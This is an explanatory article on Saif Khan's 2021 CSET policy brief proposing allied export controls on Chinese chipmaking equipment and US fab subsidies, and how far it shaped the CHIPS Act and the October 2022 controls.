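# "Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains": Saif Khan's 2021 policy brief on chip export controls and domestic fabs

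## What did the brief propose, and why?

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) is a policy brief by Saif M. Khan, then a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Khan proposed that the United States and a few allies stop selling China the machines, materials and software that a factory needs to make advanced computer chips, but keep selling it the chips themselves for civilian use. He also proposed public funding for advanced chip factories in the United States.

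According to CSET, Khan had degrees in physics and law and had spent a decade as an intellectual property lawyer. He was writing about chips for artificial intelligence at CSET by December 2019. Nine months before the brief, he and Carrick Flynn made its core argument in *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), which said that China could build frontier chip factories only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept supplying the equipment. That paper was almost entirely about denying China access to technology. Its only spending proposal was joint research with allies, and the brief added funding for American factories. Between the two, Khan catalogued the existing export rules in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020). He also mapped the industry with Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021),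 the brief's companion report.

### How a chip gets made, and by whom

Chipmaking starts with design, in which engineers decide what the chip should do and then lay out its transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. A modern chip has billions of transistors, so designers depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software. They also often license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms.

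A factory, or fab, then builds the design in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, one machine lays down a thin film and another coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the light dissolves parts of the resist. Etching tools cut the exposed pattern into the film underneath. Other tools clean and flatten the surface, and the cycle repeats, dozens of times for some chips. Finally, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into separate chips, connects each one to its outside wiring, seals it in a casing and tests it. A single chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and crosses borders 70 times or more before it reaches a customer.

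Some companies, such as Intel, design and make their own chips, while others, such as Nvidia and AMD, only design them and hire a foundry, a fab that makes chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry company is Taiwan's TSMC. The industry names each generation of manufacturing technology, called a node, in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced nodes. Each new node roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area. When Khan wrote, the most advanced node was 5 nm.

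Lithography does the most to determine how advanced a fab's chips can be. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which fabs need to mass-produce 5 nm chips. ASML and Japan's Nikon are the only makers of the next most advanced type, argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines.

Khan and colleagues estimated who held what share of each step in 2019, counting companies by the location of their headquarters:

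| Step | US | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 96% | <1% | 3% | 0% | 0% | <1% |
| Chip design | 47% | 19% | 10% | 6% | 10% | 5% |
| Fabrication | 33% | 22% | 10% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Fab equipment | 44% | 2% | 29% | <1% | 23% | 1% |
| Packaging and testing | 28% | 13% | 7% | 29% | 5% | 14% |
| Whole chain, by value | 39% | 16% | 14% | 12% | 11% | 6% |

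The numbers in China's row are small, but its share of the world's chipmaking capacity grew fast, from a negligible level in 2000 to 20 percent in 2020. Foreign companies owned more than 40 percent of the capacity in China, and most of the capacity there used old technology. The most advanced chips a Chinese company could make were 14 nm, three generations and six years behind the frontier, and only on a small scale. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could process 6,000 wafers a month at that node, or 0.2 percent of world capacity for logic chips (which calculate rather than store data) at 16 nm and below.

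Khan estimated China's subsidies to its chip industry at $15 billion a year. The figure is rough, since he showed no calculation and cited only a March 2018 Bloomberg article about a plan to raise up to $31.5 billion. His breakdown of where the money went covers a smaller sum, an initial $12.7 billion, which Khan and Flynn had earlier described as one state fund's spending up to 2017. Fabs received 65 percent of it, chip designers 17 percent, and equipment and materials together 8 percent. SMIC's subsidies came to over 40 percent of its revenue, compared with roughly 1 to 3 percent for Intel, TSMC and Samsung, but those three are so much bigger that each received about as much money as SMIC.

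### The controls already in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, already required licences to export many chip technologies to China. It reviewed applications case by case and, Khan found, had approved most of them. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019, mainly because the control lists had come to cover less of that equipment.

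BIS was harder on particular companies. In 2019 it cut the telecoms firm Huawei off from direct American exports, but Huawei could still buy chips from TSMC. BIS closed that gap on 15 May 2020, according to the trade-law firm Barnes Richardson, by widening the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology, software or equipment. On 18 December BIS put SMIC on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face extra licensing requirements. The terms were mild, because BIS would presume against a licence only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, as Hogan Lovells explained in *BIS adds 70+ entities to Entity List, including many in China*. Khan thought this restricted almost nothing, since fabs typically use the same American machines to make 14 nm chips, and almost all of those machines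 therefore remained under case-by-case review.

The most consequential restriction was the Dutch government's 2019 decision, under American pressure, not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV equipment to China. Khan judged that this kept Chinese fabs from advancing beyond 7 nm.

### Two aims

Khan's first aim was to keep China dependent on imported advanced chips. This would give exporting countries leverage over how the chips were used. They would refuse to supply the Chinese military, supercomputing centres and projects such as AI-driven surveillance, but sell freely to ordinary commercial buyers. The commercial sales were as important to the plan as the refusals. Khan and Flynn had warned that if Chinese companies could not import chips for peaceful purposes, they would turn to Chinese fabs, making China less dependent on imports.

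Khan's other aim was to keep production of advanced chips in the United States and allied democracies. He worried that foreign fabs might be inaccessible in a crisis, and that a government with influence over a foreign fab could plant a backdoor in its chips for spying or sabotage.

### The argument, premise by premise

The brief's proposals rest on Khan's claim that advanced chips make dangerous capabilities possible, including artificial intelligence, autonomous drones, codebreaking, hypersonic weapons and nuclear weapons. He claimed only that such work is not cost-effective on older chips, not that it is impossible. By Khan's own account, the Pentagon had its custom chips made in American foundries, none of which was more advanced than 12 nm, so a good deal of military electronics evidently runs on technology well behind the frontier. He saw this as a danger to future American weapons,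 but it also suggests that his claim is stronger for work that needs a lot of computing power, such as training AI systems or simulating a warhead, than for the circuits inside a missile.

Chipmakers also keep dropping out as each node costs more than the last. Khan and Flynn counted 94 with current or planned capacity at 180 nm or better, but only three at 5 nm. A frontier fab cost more than $10 billion. If the market can support only a few such fabs, a state-funded Chinese fab that reaches the frontier displaces one in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. Khan therefore treated China's progress as a threat to allied supply, not just as extra competition.

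China's subsidies mostly paid for things made in other countries. Equipment makes up as much as 80 percent of the cost of building a fab, and by late 2018 China was the second-largest importer of American chipmaking equipment, ahead of Taiwan, which had more fab capacity. Only 8 percent of the early subsidies went to the equipment and materials industries, so China could build fabs and still be unable to equip them by itself.

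Khan used the term "chokepoints" for inputs that advanced chip production needs and that only the United States and its allies supply, which means they can withhold them from countries that rely on imports. American, Dutch and Japanese firms held over 90 percent of the equipment market. In an endnote, Khan wrote that a robust chokepoint should be tangible, hard to copy, expensive, dependent on know-how that people learn only through practice, and available from few suppliers. EUV machines meet all of these criteria. Design software is a weaker chokepoint because users can pirate it, even though American firms dominate the market, and Khan ranked his options accordingly. He also wrote that these inputs came only from allied countries "for now", and the brief's forecasts depend partly on how long that would last.

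Khan also addressed the concern of equipment makers and their governments that controls on China's fabs would mean lost sales. He argued that other customers would eventually replace those sales, because world demand for chips does not depend on where they are made. If SMIC could not supply a Chinese phone maker, for example, the phone maker would buy from TSMC, which would need more capacity. Since a given output of chips requires a roughly fixed set of equipment, TSMC would order the machines that SMIC would have ordered. Khan cited ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who had said of the Dutch licence decision that if ASML could not ship to "customer A or country B" it would ship to others.

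Khan acknowledged several weaknesses in this mechanism. Chinese subsidies had encouraged purchases beyond market demand, and those sales would be lost. A new frontier fab takes about three years to build, so there would be a gap in orders, which he proposed covering with research funding. If fabs elsewhere were already at full capacity, chip prices would rise in the meantime. The mechanism also needs every producing country to take part, since otherwise China would buy from those that didn't.

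Khan's evidence for the premise was also slight. It consisted of a paper by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on strategic goods in general and a chief executive's remark about his own company's prospects. Khan and Flynn had used the premise to forecast that China's share of world fab capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 percent. They calculated the lower figure by subtracting all Chinese capacity at 45 nm and below, which assumes that the controls succeed completely.

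### Fabs at home

Demand that shifted away from China would not necessarily have shifted to the United States. TSMC and Samsung, the leading foundries, might well have put the new capacity in Taiwan and South Korea if left to choose. That would have met the goal of producing chips in friendly countries but left American chip designers as reliant on foreign fabs as before.

The United States already relied heavily on foreign fabs. Only 10 percent of the world's fab capacity was in the country, and that share had fallen by two-thirds since 1990. (The 33 percent in the table above is American companies' share of the market, which includes what they make abroad.) GlobalFoundries, the top foundry operator in the United States, had announced in 2018 that it would not develop processes more advanced than 12 nm. Intel had more advanced fabs in the country but used them largely for its own designs.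 Nvidia and AMD would have nowhere to make their best chips if they lost access to foreign foundries, and the Pentagon was in a similar position. TSMC had announced a 5 nm foundry in Arizona in May 2020, which Khan welcomed but described as small.

Khan proposed grants and refundable tax credits for companies that build leading-edge fabs in the United States, above all logic foundries. A refundable credit pays out even when a company owes less tax than the credit is worth. The money would go towards construction and equipment. Khan thought the subsidies were necessary because a September 2020 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association found that a fab costs more to own in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore or China. The association lobbies for the industry and its members stood to receive the subsidies, so the finding deserves some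 caution. Khan named no sum for the fabs. Congress had just authorised such grants in the defence act for fiscal year 2021 but had not yet appropriated the money, and he urged it to fund them in full.

The grants and export controls were meant to reinforce each other. The controls would keep China's subsidised chipmakers from making the most advanced chips and shift demand to fabs in other countries. The grants would bring some of the resulting construction to the United States, and the new fabs would buy equipment that toolmakers could no longer sell to China. Public research funding would also make up for the toolmakers' losses and give allied governments a reason to join the controls.

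Khan warned that governments should not use export controls for purely economic ends, because rivals retaliate and both sides end up poorer. That warning is in some tension with his expectation that the controls' benefits would include new fabs in the United States and allied countries. The justification for those fabs has to be security of supply rather than economic gain, and the Chinese government had little reason to accept that distinction.

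The brief also proposed four other policies. Khan wanted Washington to drop tariffs that hurt American industry, such as the 25 percent duty on chips that American fabs made and Chinese plants packaged. He favoured stricter screening of Chinese investments in chip firms, to stop know-how leaking out through acquisitions and joint ventures. American employers needed a licence before showing controlled technical data to a Chinese national without a green card. Khan asked for exemptions and faster decisions, arguing that strict enforcement would send experienced engineers home to China. He also wanted the United States and its allies to challenge China's subsidies at the World Trade Organization or negotiate an end to them. In return for China ending its subsidies, he said, Washington should offer to drop the more stringent versions of the export controls.

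## How were the export controls supposed to work?

Khan set out his proposed export controls as a decision tree. The United States and its allies would start by withholding the machines, materials and software that China needs to build and run advanced fabs. If the allies could not agree on that, or it did not work, they would try to slow China's chip designers instead. If either step worked, China would depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, and those suppliers' governments could choose which Chinese users got them.

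Khan puts fabs first because their machines are more robust chokepoints, being harder to copy than design software. To find possible chokepoints, he and his colleagues had used their own judgement to grade China's abilities in every segment of the industry, then picked out the segments where those abilities were low or absent.

### Which machines to withhold

The simplest version, option 1A, covers lithography alone. The Netherlands would keep refusing to license EUV machines, and both it and Japan would stop selling China ArF immersion machines. A fab that can't get the lithography machine for a node has no reason to buy the other tools for that production line, so Washington would need only two partners to stop the fab from equipping the line. Khan also proposed that Japan withhold the tools that coat and develop photoresist, and that the United States and Germany withhold the light sources,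 mirrors and lasers that go into EUV machines, to make it harder for Chinese firms to build their own. Controls would also remain on electron-beam tools, which are too slow for mass production but could make small batches of military chips.

This option depends on the Dutch, who might refuse, and it would let China concentrate its subsidies on a single problem. Lithography controls are also less precise than Khan thought. He liked them partly because he expected them to target particular nodes, but the same immersion machine can print 28 nm chips and, with more effort, 7 nm ones. To enforce a threshold between the two, officials would need to know which fab a machine was going to and what it would make there.

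Option 1B would apply if the Dutch did not take part. The United States and Japan would lead controls on other tools, such as those that etch a wafer one layer of atoms at a time, implant ions in it, or measure it and inspect it for defects. Britain, Taiwan and a few others make some of these tools and might have to join. Khan thought Japan was likely to cooperate, but he expected this option to lose its effect sooner because China's toolmakers had better prospects outside lithography. Many of the tools also work at several nodes, so licensing officers would have to approve a machine for an older fab, refuse the same machine for an advanced one, and trust the buyer not to move it. Khan thought the risk of buyers moving machines was low, since the machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the maker's help to install. Governments could also inspect the fabs or refuse licences to any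 company that also owned an advanced one.

Under option 1C, the allies would control everything covered by the other two options. This is the most complicated version and needs the most partners. But China would have to replace all the tools at once, and might decide that importing chips was cheaper. Khan also thought the Dutch and Japanese would be more willing to give up sales if American firms gave up some too. He admitted in an endnote that this sacrifice was partly symbolic, because Chinese fabs that could not buy lithography machines would buy fewer of the American tools that work alongside them anyway.

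### Materials and software

Option 2 adds photomasks and photoresists. Photoresist is a consumable, like printer ink, so cutting it off would hurt fabs that China had already built, while a ban on machines mainly stops new ones. Khan pointed to July 2019, when Japan restricted exports of photoresist and two other chemicals to South Korea, putting Samsung's fabs in jeopardy. Such restrictions can also backfire. South Korean companies began developing their own replacements and looking for other suppliers of one of the chemicals, and Japan partly reversed the measure within six months.

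Under option 3, Washington would stop American software firms from supporting advanced Chinese fabs. Each fab produces a process design kit, a set of files describing what its manufacturing process can do, which software firms use to adapt their design tools to that fab. Without the adapted tools, customers cannot design chips for the fab, and it stands idle. Export controls might not apply to this support, because the kit travels from China to the United States. If the American firm sends nothing controlled back, there may be no export to forbid, and Khan conceded that the government might need to use another law.

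The fallback options target China's chip designers. The United States could deny them design software (4A) or, with Britain, ready-made circuit designs (4B), and the countries with leading fabs could keep those fabs' process design kits from Chinese software firms (5). Khan recommended the first two only if controls on equipment and materials failed, and only for the most advanced or specialised work. Those two controls would reduce American and British firms' revenue, and Chinese designers could keep using pirated copies.

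### Where to draw the line

Each of these controls needs a threshold, the node at which a Chinese fab becomes too advanced to supply. Khan compared four thresholds. The table shows his estimates of what each would cost toolmakers and how it would affect China. The cost multiples compare the chips China could still make to 5 nm chips, the best available at the time.

| Controls apply at and below | China's projected spending on the affected equipment, 2021 | Toolmakers' lost gross margin over two years | Cost of the chips left to China, relative to 5 nm | Effect on China's fabs |
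|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion | 25 times | Keep substantial existing capacity, add no more |
| 28 nm | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion | 13 times | Keep a small amount, add no more |
| 16 nm | $1.1 billion | $0.92 billion | 5 times | Struggle to maintain very little, add no more |
| 5 nm | $0 | Minimal | Less than 2 times | Have none and build none |

The thresholds correspond to changes in chipmaking technology. Most chipmakers adopted immersion lithography at 45 nm and needed it by 28 nm. By 16 or 14 nm, they had all switched to transistors that stand up from the surface of the chip, which require different tools to make. At 5 nm, they needed EUV lithography.

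Khan called a 45 nm limit the boldest choice but expected less from it than the table might suggest, because SMIC already had many immersion machines making 40 nm chips and a ban would come too late to affect much of China's supply. He thought a limit of 28 or 16 nm would work for longer. Moving the limit from 28 to 16 nm would cut toolmakers' losses by about 85 percent, because China was buying little equipment for the more advanced nodes. Chinese toolmakers were also not yet making a comprehensive effort to replace that equipment. But China would keep access to chips five times as costly as the best, rather than thirteen times. A 5 nm limit would cost almost nothing and change very little, so Khan kept it as a fallback in case China learned to make every advanced tool except EUV.

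### Paying the toolmakers

Khan expected fabs elsewhere to replace the lost Chinese orders eventually, so he proposed compensating toolmakers only until then. He used a projection that fabs in China would spend $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021. About $12.5 billion of that would go to American, Japanese and Dutch firms, which had 94 percent of the market. Their gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the machines, was 45 percent. If the controls covered every fab in China, these firms would therefore lose $5.6 billion in margin a year, or $11.2 billion over two years. The two-year loss would fall to $6.3 billion if the controls covered only equipment for 28 nm and below, which accounted for 56.4 percent of the spending. For 16 nm and below, which accounted for 8.2 percent, it would be $920 million.

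Khan used gross margin because a company that loses a sale also avoids the cost of building the machine. Gross margin covers research, administration and profit. A toolmaker that received its lost gross margin from the government would be no worse off than if it had made the sale.

Khan got the two years by starting from the roughly three years it takes to build a new leading-edge fab. He subtracted three months for toolmakers' order backlog, multiplying its share of a year's revenue (about half) by the time it took to fill (about six months). He subtracted another three months because he assumed companies would have that much warning of the controls and could start planning fabs elsewhere. He subtracted the last six months because toolmakers begin delivering before a building is finished.

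Khan described the totals as illustrative, and they are sensitive to these assumptions. Each further year without replacement orders would add $5.6 billion at the broadest setting. He also left out the purchases that Chinese subsidies had encouraged beyond market demand, which no other customer would replace. But the $13.2 billion appears to include spending by foreign-owned fabs in China, and he was willing to exempt many of those, which would make the loss smaller.

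The money would come as research funding from an American agency such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm. The agency would pay for joint projects with the affected companies, including foreign ones, on early-stage technology that the whole industry could use. Khan argued that such research has large benefits for society and doesn't favour one competitor over another. Fab toolmakers were already spending about $9.4 billion a year on research, and the 28 nm payments would add a third to that for two years. Khan doubted that companies could expand their research so fast, and thought they might have to use the public money in place of some of their own. In that case, much of the money would just compensate them.

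### Conditions for success

Licensing officers usually approved applications under case-by-case review. Khan wanted a presumption of denial for any Chinese fab, meaning officials would refuse a licence unless there was a special reason to grant it. He wanted Congress to check that they followed this rule. He thought lenient review could harm American firms nearly as much as a ban, because customers who feared delays or refusals would switch to foreign suppliers. His source was a filing by Lam Research, an American toolmaker with an interest in lighter rules.

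American, Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers also had advanced fabs in China. Khan suggested that governments could go on allowing supplies to these fabs as long as the owners obeyed the allies' controls on selling chips, but should refuse equipment for any new ones. He also wanted the controls to cover technical data, so that foreign engineers could not repair the machines Chinese fabs already had.

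Khan argued that governments should control an item only if China could not make it and every country that produced it joined in. When Washington stopped China's national supercomputing centres from buying Intel chips, the centres bought Chinese-designed processors instead. After the United States restricted satellite exports on its own, companies in allied countries began making satellites for the customers that American firms could no longer serve.

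Khan proposed that producing countries coordinate their export controls in a new forum, in particular the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and Britain. The obvious existing place to coordinate was the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, but he expected agreement among its 42 members, including Russia, to be slow and difficult. Members of the new forum would agree on what to control, how to decide on licences and which companies to blacklist, and each would then change its own laws. If a company moved production to a country outside the group, members could extend their rules to cover it there.

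In its April comments to the Commerce Department, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) preferred to coordinate through existing bodies such as Wassenaar. Its position may have differed little from Khan's, since he had cited an earlier filing by the association as similar to his own proposal. Getting the governments to join was probably the harder problem. In March 2022 Washington proposed a chip industry alliance with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but Seoul reportedly found it not "fully acceptable", according to *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

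### Could the United States act alone?

The best-known warning against unilateral controls is *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan 2020), a study that the industry association commissioned from Boston Consulting Group. It estimated that a complete ban on American chip sales to Chinese customers would cost American chip companies 37 percent of their revenue and reduce their share of the world market from 48 to 30 percent. Leaving the existing restrictions in place would cost them 16 percent of revenue. Established non-American suppliers could already provide about 73 percent of the chips that Chinese customers bought. As sales fell, American firms would cut research, by 30 to 60 percent under a full ban. Their products would then fall behind, and they would lose customers in other countries too.

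Khan accepted this and cited the study in support of acting with allies. The study is a weak argument against his main proposal, because Varas and Varadarajan modelled a ban on chips rather than chipmaking machines, and assumed that Asian and European chipmakers would keep their American tools and remain free to sell to China. They wrote that their findings supported a "targeted and multilateral approach". But they did not estimate how joint controls would affect toolmakers, so the study doesn't confirm Khan's expectation that those firms would recover.

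Douglas Fuller, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at City University of Hong Kong, challenged the strategy more directly. In *Cutting Off Our Nose to Spite Our Face* (2020), he argued that American dominance in chipmaking tools was fragile. People in the industry told him that Japanese and other firms could make every tool that only Americans then sold, and that Japanese firms could fill the gaps in about two years. Re-equipping a fab would take another 12 to 15 months. After the US government blacklisted the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, Japan's Tokyo Electron told other Chinese fabs that American equipment carried political risk, and American toolmakers said this lost them sales.

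Khan, who used Fuller's estimate of the time needed to re-equip a fab, replied to him in an endnote. He agreed that Japanese firms might try to replace American tools, but thought it would be "a tall order for the next decade", especially for measurement and inspection. His evidence was the American share of those markets, which figures reproduced by Fuller put at 83 percent for wafer inspection and defect review in 2018. But Fuller's point was about who could learn to make the tools, which current market share doesn't measure. Fuller's own evidence was anonymous interviews, and he also reported a private industry study that estimated it would take four to six years to build a fab without American equipment. The study listed high-end inspection among the main obstacles, which supports Khan on where replacement would be hardest, but not on its taking a full decade.

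Khan and Fuller were closer on policy than on timing. Fuller was writing mainly about the unilateral controls on Huawei, which he wanted Washington to drop or soften. If the United States was determined to keep the latest nodes out of Chinese fabs, he thought it would do better to work with allies and control only equipment, while encouraging new fabs elsewhere to give the Dutch other customers. Khan's plan was similar, but Fuller would have restricted only the latest nodes and the most advanced EUV machines, while Khan was prepared to extend controls back to 28 nm or further.

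Six months after the brief, Bown (2021) drew a similar conclusion from the history of the Huawei controls in *The Missing Chips*. He wrote that restrictions by the United States alone "were bound to flop" because Huawei could buy chips from other countries, and that threatening to cut off foreign chipmakers from American tools would work only until they found other tools. He recommended that the United States and its allies agree on stricter limits on fewer technologies, and that they set up a research consortium to make up for lost revenue. He wanted the allies to fund it jointly, partly to stop them from competing over subsidies, whereas Khan had proposed that an American agency pay.

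### Who could still buy chips

Khan wanted ordinary Chinese buyers to remain able to buy advanced chips, partly because he thought a broader ban could severely and irreparably harm American chip companies, several of which earned about a quarter of their revenue in China. Unlike toolmakers, chip companies could not expect the lost demand to reappear elsewhere.

Khan also argued that commercial sales would help American and allied firms more than Chinese subsidies could help their rivals. He put China's private spending on American and allied chips at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, compared with $15 billion in subsidies. Estimates of that spending in his endnotes range from more than $300 billion for all chip imports to less than $100 billion excluding chips re-exported in finished devices. Spending exceeds subsidies across most of that range, though by less at the lower end.

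Refusing military buyers would affect few sales. The American military used less than 1 percent of the world's chips, and Khan doubted that China's military used much more. This keeps the cost to exporters low but makes the policy hard to enforce, because a buyer that needs so few chips can hide among commercial buyers. Fuller had already heard from a representative of a small software vendor that at least one blacklisted Chinese company had set up a shell company to license design software.

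Khan offered several ways to impose the restrictions. He preferred that the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, home to all the companies with the most advanced fabs, control exports directly (option 6A). If they could not agree, Washington could use the foreign direct product rule (6B), since no advanced fab could run without American equipment. The rule had already worked against Huawei, when TSMC complied with it. But because it imposed American law on allies, Khan wanted to reserve it for major security risks or use it as a bargaining tool. Washington could also amend its de minimis rule (6C), which covers foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content. That rule did not count the value of an American design inside a finished chip. If China built advanced fabs anyway, exporters would have to withhold chip designs too (7).

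Cloud computing remained a gap, because it lets a customer use chips in someone else's data centre without importing them. A Chinese organisation could set up a shell company in the United States and rent as much computing power as it wanted. Under option 8, cloud providers would check the identity and purpose of anyone making very large purchases, and might need a licence wherever exporting the same chips would require one. Khan had not settled on a legal instrument for this.

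### Monitoring AI chips

Khan applied the same approach to the chips used to train advanced AI systems, including graphics processors (GPUs), chips that customers can reconfigure after purchase (FPGAs) and chips designed specifically for AI training. He limited the proposal to server-grade chips made at about 16 nm or below. Phone chips were too weak to matter, and ordinary processors were too slow and expensive for AI training.

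Exporters would begin by reporting who bought such chips, which types and how many. The reports would also cover resales and chips inside larger computers, and could be filed quarterly to limit paperwork. Governments would restrict a buyer only if they found that it was using AI for military purposes, or developing it so unsafely or unethically that competitors might cut corners on safety too. Khan imagined a foreign government building a large AI system to find software vulnerabilities for cyberattacks on the United States and its allies. Those countries could withhold chips from the project while investing in AI for their own defence.

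Khan called the foreign direct product rule the "simplest and most powerful" instrument for this proposal, although elsewhere he had treated it as a last resort. Controls on American chip designs would leave a gap, because Chinese companies could design their own AI chips and have TSMC make them. Under the reporting scheme, sales records can show that a company has enough chips to train a large system, but not what it is training or how carefully. Khan did not explain how governments would find that out, or who would decide that a project was unsafe.

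## How much did the brief shape the CHIPS Act and the October 2022 controls?

In August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which put public money into American chip factories. Two months later BIS restricted China's access to chipmaking equipment and AI chips. Khan had proposed something close to both policies, and by then he had joined the administration.

The brief could have influenced the CHIPS Act and the October 2022 export controls if officials used its text, if Khan took its ideas into government himself, or if a wider circle of researchers did. For the export controls, there is good evidence that the wider circle carried these ideas into government, fair evidence that Khan did, and poor evidence that officials used the text. For the CHIPS Act, there is hardly any evidence of influence.

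### From think tank to White House

Most of the public evidence on the origins of the controls comes from interviews with officials. The Wire China, a news magazine, interviewed more than two dozen for a September 2025 article. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a history of the administration's China policy, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). In both accounts, a large role was played by people from CSET and from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created to study how AI would affect national security. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told The Wire China that CSET and NSCAI were the two most influential institutions outside government in thinking through such policies.

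Jason Matheny, the director of CSET, became a deputy assistant to the president, in a post split between the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. His CSET colleague Tarun Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Chris McGuire, who had led research at NSCAI, joined Chhabra's team. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace history, McGuire and Chhabra, together with the NSC's economics staff, led the search for chokepoints in the chip supply chain and legal ways to use them.

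Khan joined the NSC as a director for technology and national security. *Saif Khan*, a profile from IFP, a think tank where he later became a fellow, says he worked on chips, AI and quantum technology at the NSC. A biography from ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, confirms the post. Neither gives dates, but The Wire China places him in the administration by 2021. He also coordinated AI policy as a counselor to the Commerce Secretary and advised the House committee on competition with China. The House created that committee in 2023, so he advised it after the October 2022 rule.

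How much Khan contributed to the rule is harder to establish. The Wire China names him in the group that turned the rule's ideas into a plan, but several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect, and one from the Commerce Department said Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". The export controls chapter of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace history does not mention Khan in its text. He evidently took part, and his job covered the subject of his brief, but neither account attributes a particular decision to him.

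Both accounts also depend on the memories of participants, who might overstate their own side's role. Chivvis and Hsia acknowledge this risk and thank Chhabra and McGuire among those who helped them. But in *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Chhabra credited Matt Pottinger, who had worked on China policy in Trump's NSC, with getting the effort started in 2018 and 2019. McGuire similarly said the Trump administration had shown that the government had the legal tools it needed. By the time Biden took office, Washington had already used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei and persuaded the Dutch to withhold EUV machines.

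### Which came first?

The brief appeared too late to be the origin of the controls. According to The Wire China, the officials from CSET and NSCAI received instructions to start work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, which ended on 20 January 2021. The brief came out that month and mentions a Chinese order issued in 2021, so Khan was still revising it in January.

Someone in the transition could have seen a draft of the brief. They could also have read Khan and Flynn's April 2020 paper, which already contained the core argument about equipment. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was working on the problem too. Its *Draft Final Report* (2021) is dated the same month as the brief, and the commission recommended export controls on China to Congress that year. The idea is therefore difficult to credit to any one publication.

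The hiring of CSET's researchers can also be read in two ways. They may have persuaded the new administration to control chipmaking equipment, or its leaders may have already favoured controls and hired people who knew how to design them. The early instruction fits the second reading a little better, but it doesn't rule out the first, since CSET had been publishing on the subject for more than a year.

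### From strategy paper to rule

By the summer of 2021, Chhabra's directorate had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, which the NSC's committee of cabinet-level officials approved. An initial plan for the controls was ready by the end of the year. The Wire China reports that National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan asked at a Christmas party why the United States shouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The United States used the foreign direct product rule against Russia in February 2022, right after the invasion of Ukraine and almost eight months before the China rule.

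Biden had approved the China controls by early 2022, but his administration didn't issue them until October. Chivvis and Hsia attribute the delay to lobbying by chip companies and to a dispute inside the government. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments wanted stricter controls than the Treasury, Commerce and the trade representative did. Talks with the Netherlands and Japan were also moving slowly.

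Two events in the summer made officials hurry. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful AI chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Then in August House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". On 26 August the US government privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China.

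The reasoning behind the controls also differed from Khan's. The NSC team assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would have large effects later. The United States had traditionally tried to stay about two generations of chip technology ahead of China, but Sullivan said in a speech on 16 September that it must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Officials had concluded that China could soon match the computing power of advanced chips by combining many older ones, and they expected it to find ways around the extra cost and energy use. Khan had chosen his thresholds on the assumption that this cost would deter dangerous work, while the officials thought that a determined government might do the work anyway.

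### The brief and the rule compared

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) is the text of the rule. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, explained it three weeks later at CNAS, a Washington think tank, in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). The table compares the rule with the brief. The table includes limits for two kinds of memory chip: DRAM, which holds data while a computer is working, and NAND, which stores data when the power is off.

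| Issue | Khan's brief | October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for logic chips | Preferably 28 or 16 nm | 16/14 nm |
| Limits for memory chips | None separate from logic | 18 nm for DRAM, 128 layers for NAND |
| Advanced Chinese-owned fabs | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Foreign-owned fabs in China | Exempt existing ones on conditions, refuse new ones | Case-by-case review if the owner is from the US or a partner country |
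| Foreign direct product rule | Keep for major risks, or as a bargaining tool | Use immediately |
| Top AI chips for civilian buyers | Sell, but require reports | Presumption of denial |
| Help from American engineers | Control technical data | Control technical data and the work itself |
| Allies | Act together | Act first, then seek agreement |

Khan's 16 nm option for logic chips closely matches the limit in the October 2022 controls. Estevez gave that limit as 14 nm, and Allen, in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), gave it as 16 nm. They meant the same generation of technology, which TSMC calls 16 nm and SMIC calls 14 nm. Both Khan's option and the controls set the limit at the switch to FinFET (upright) transistors.

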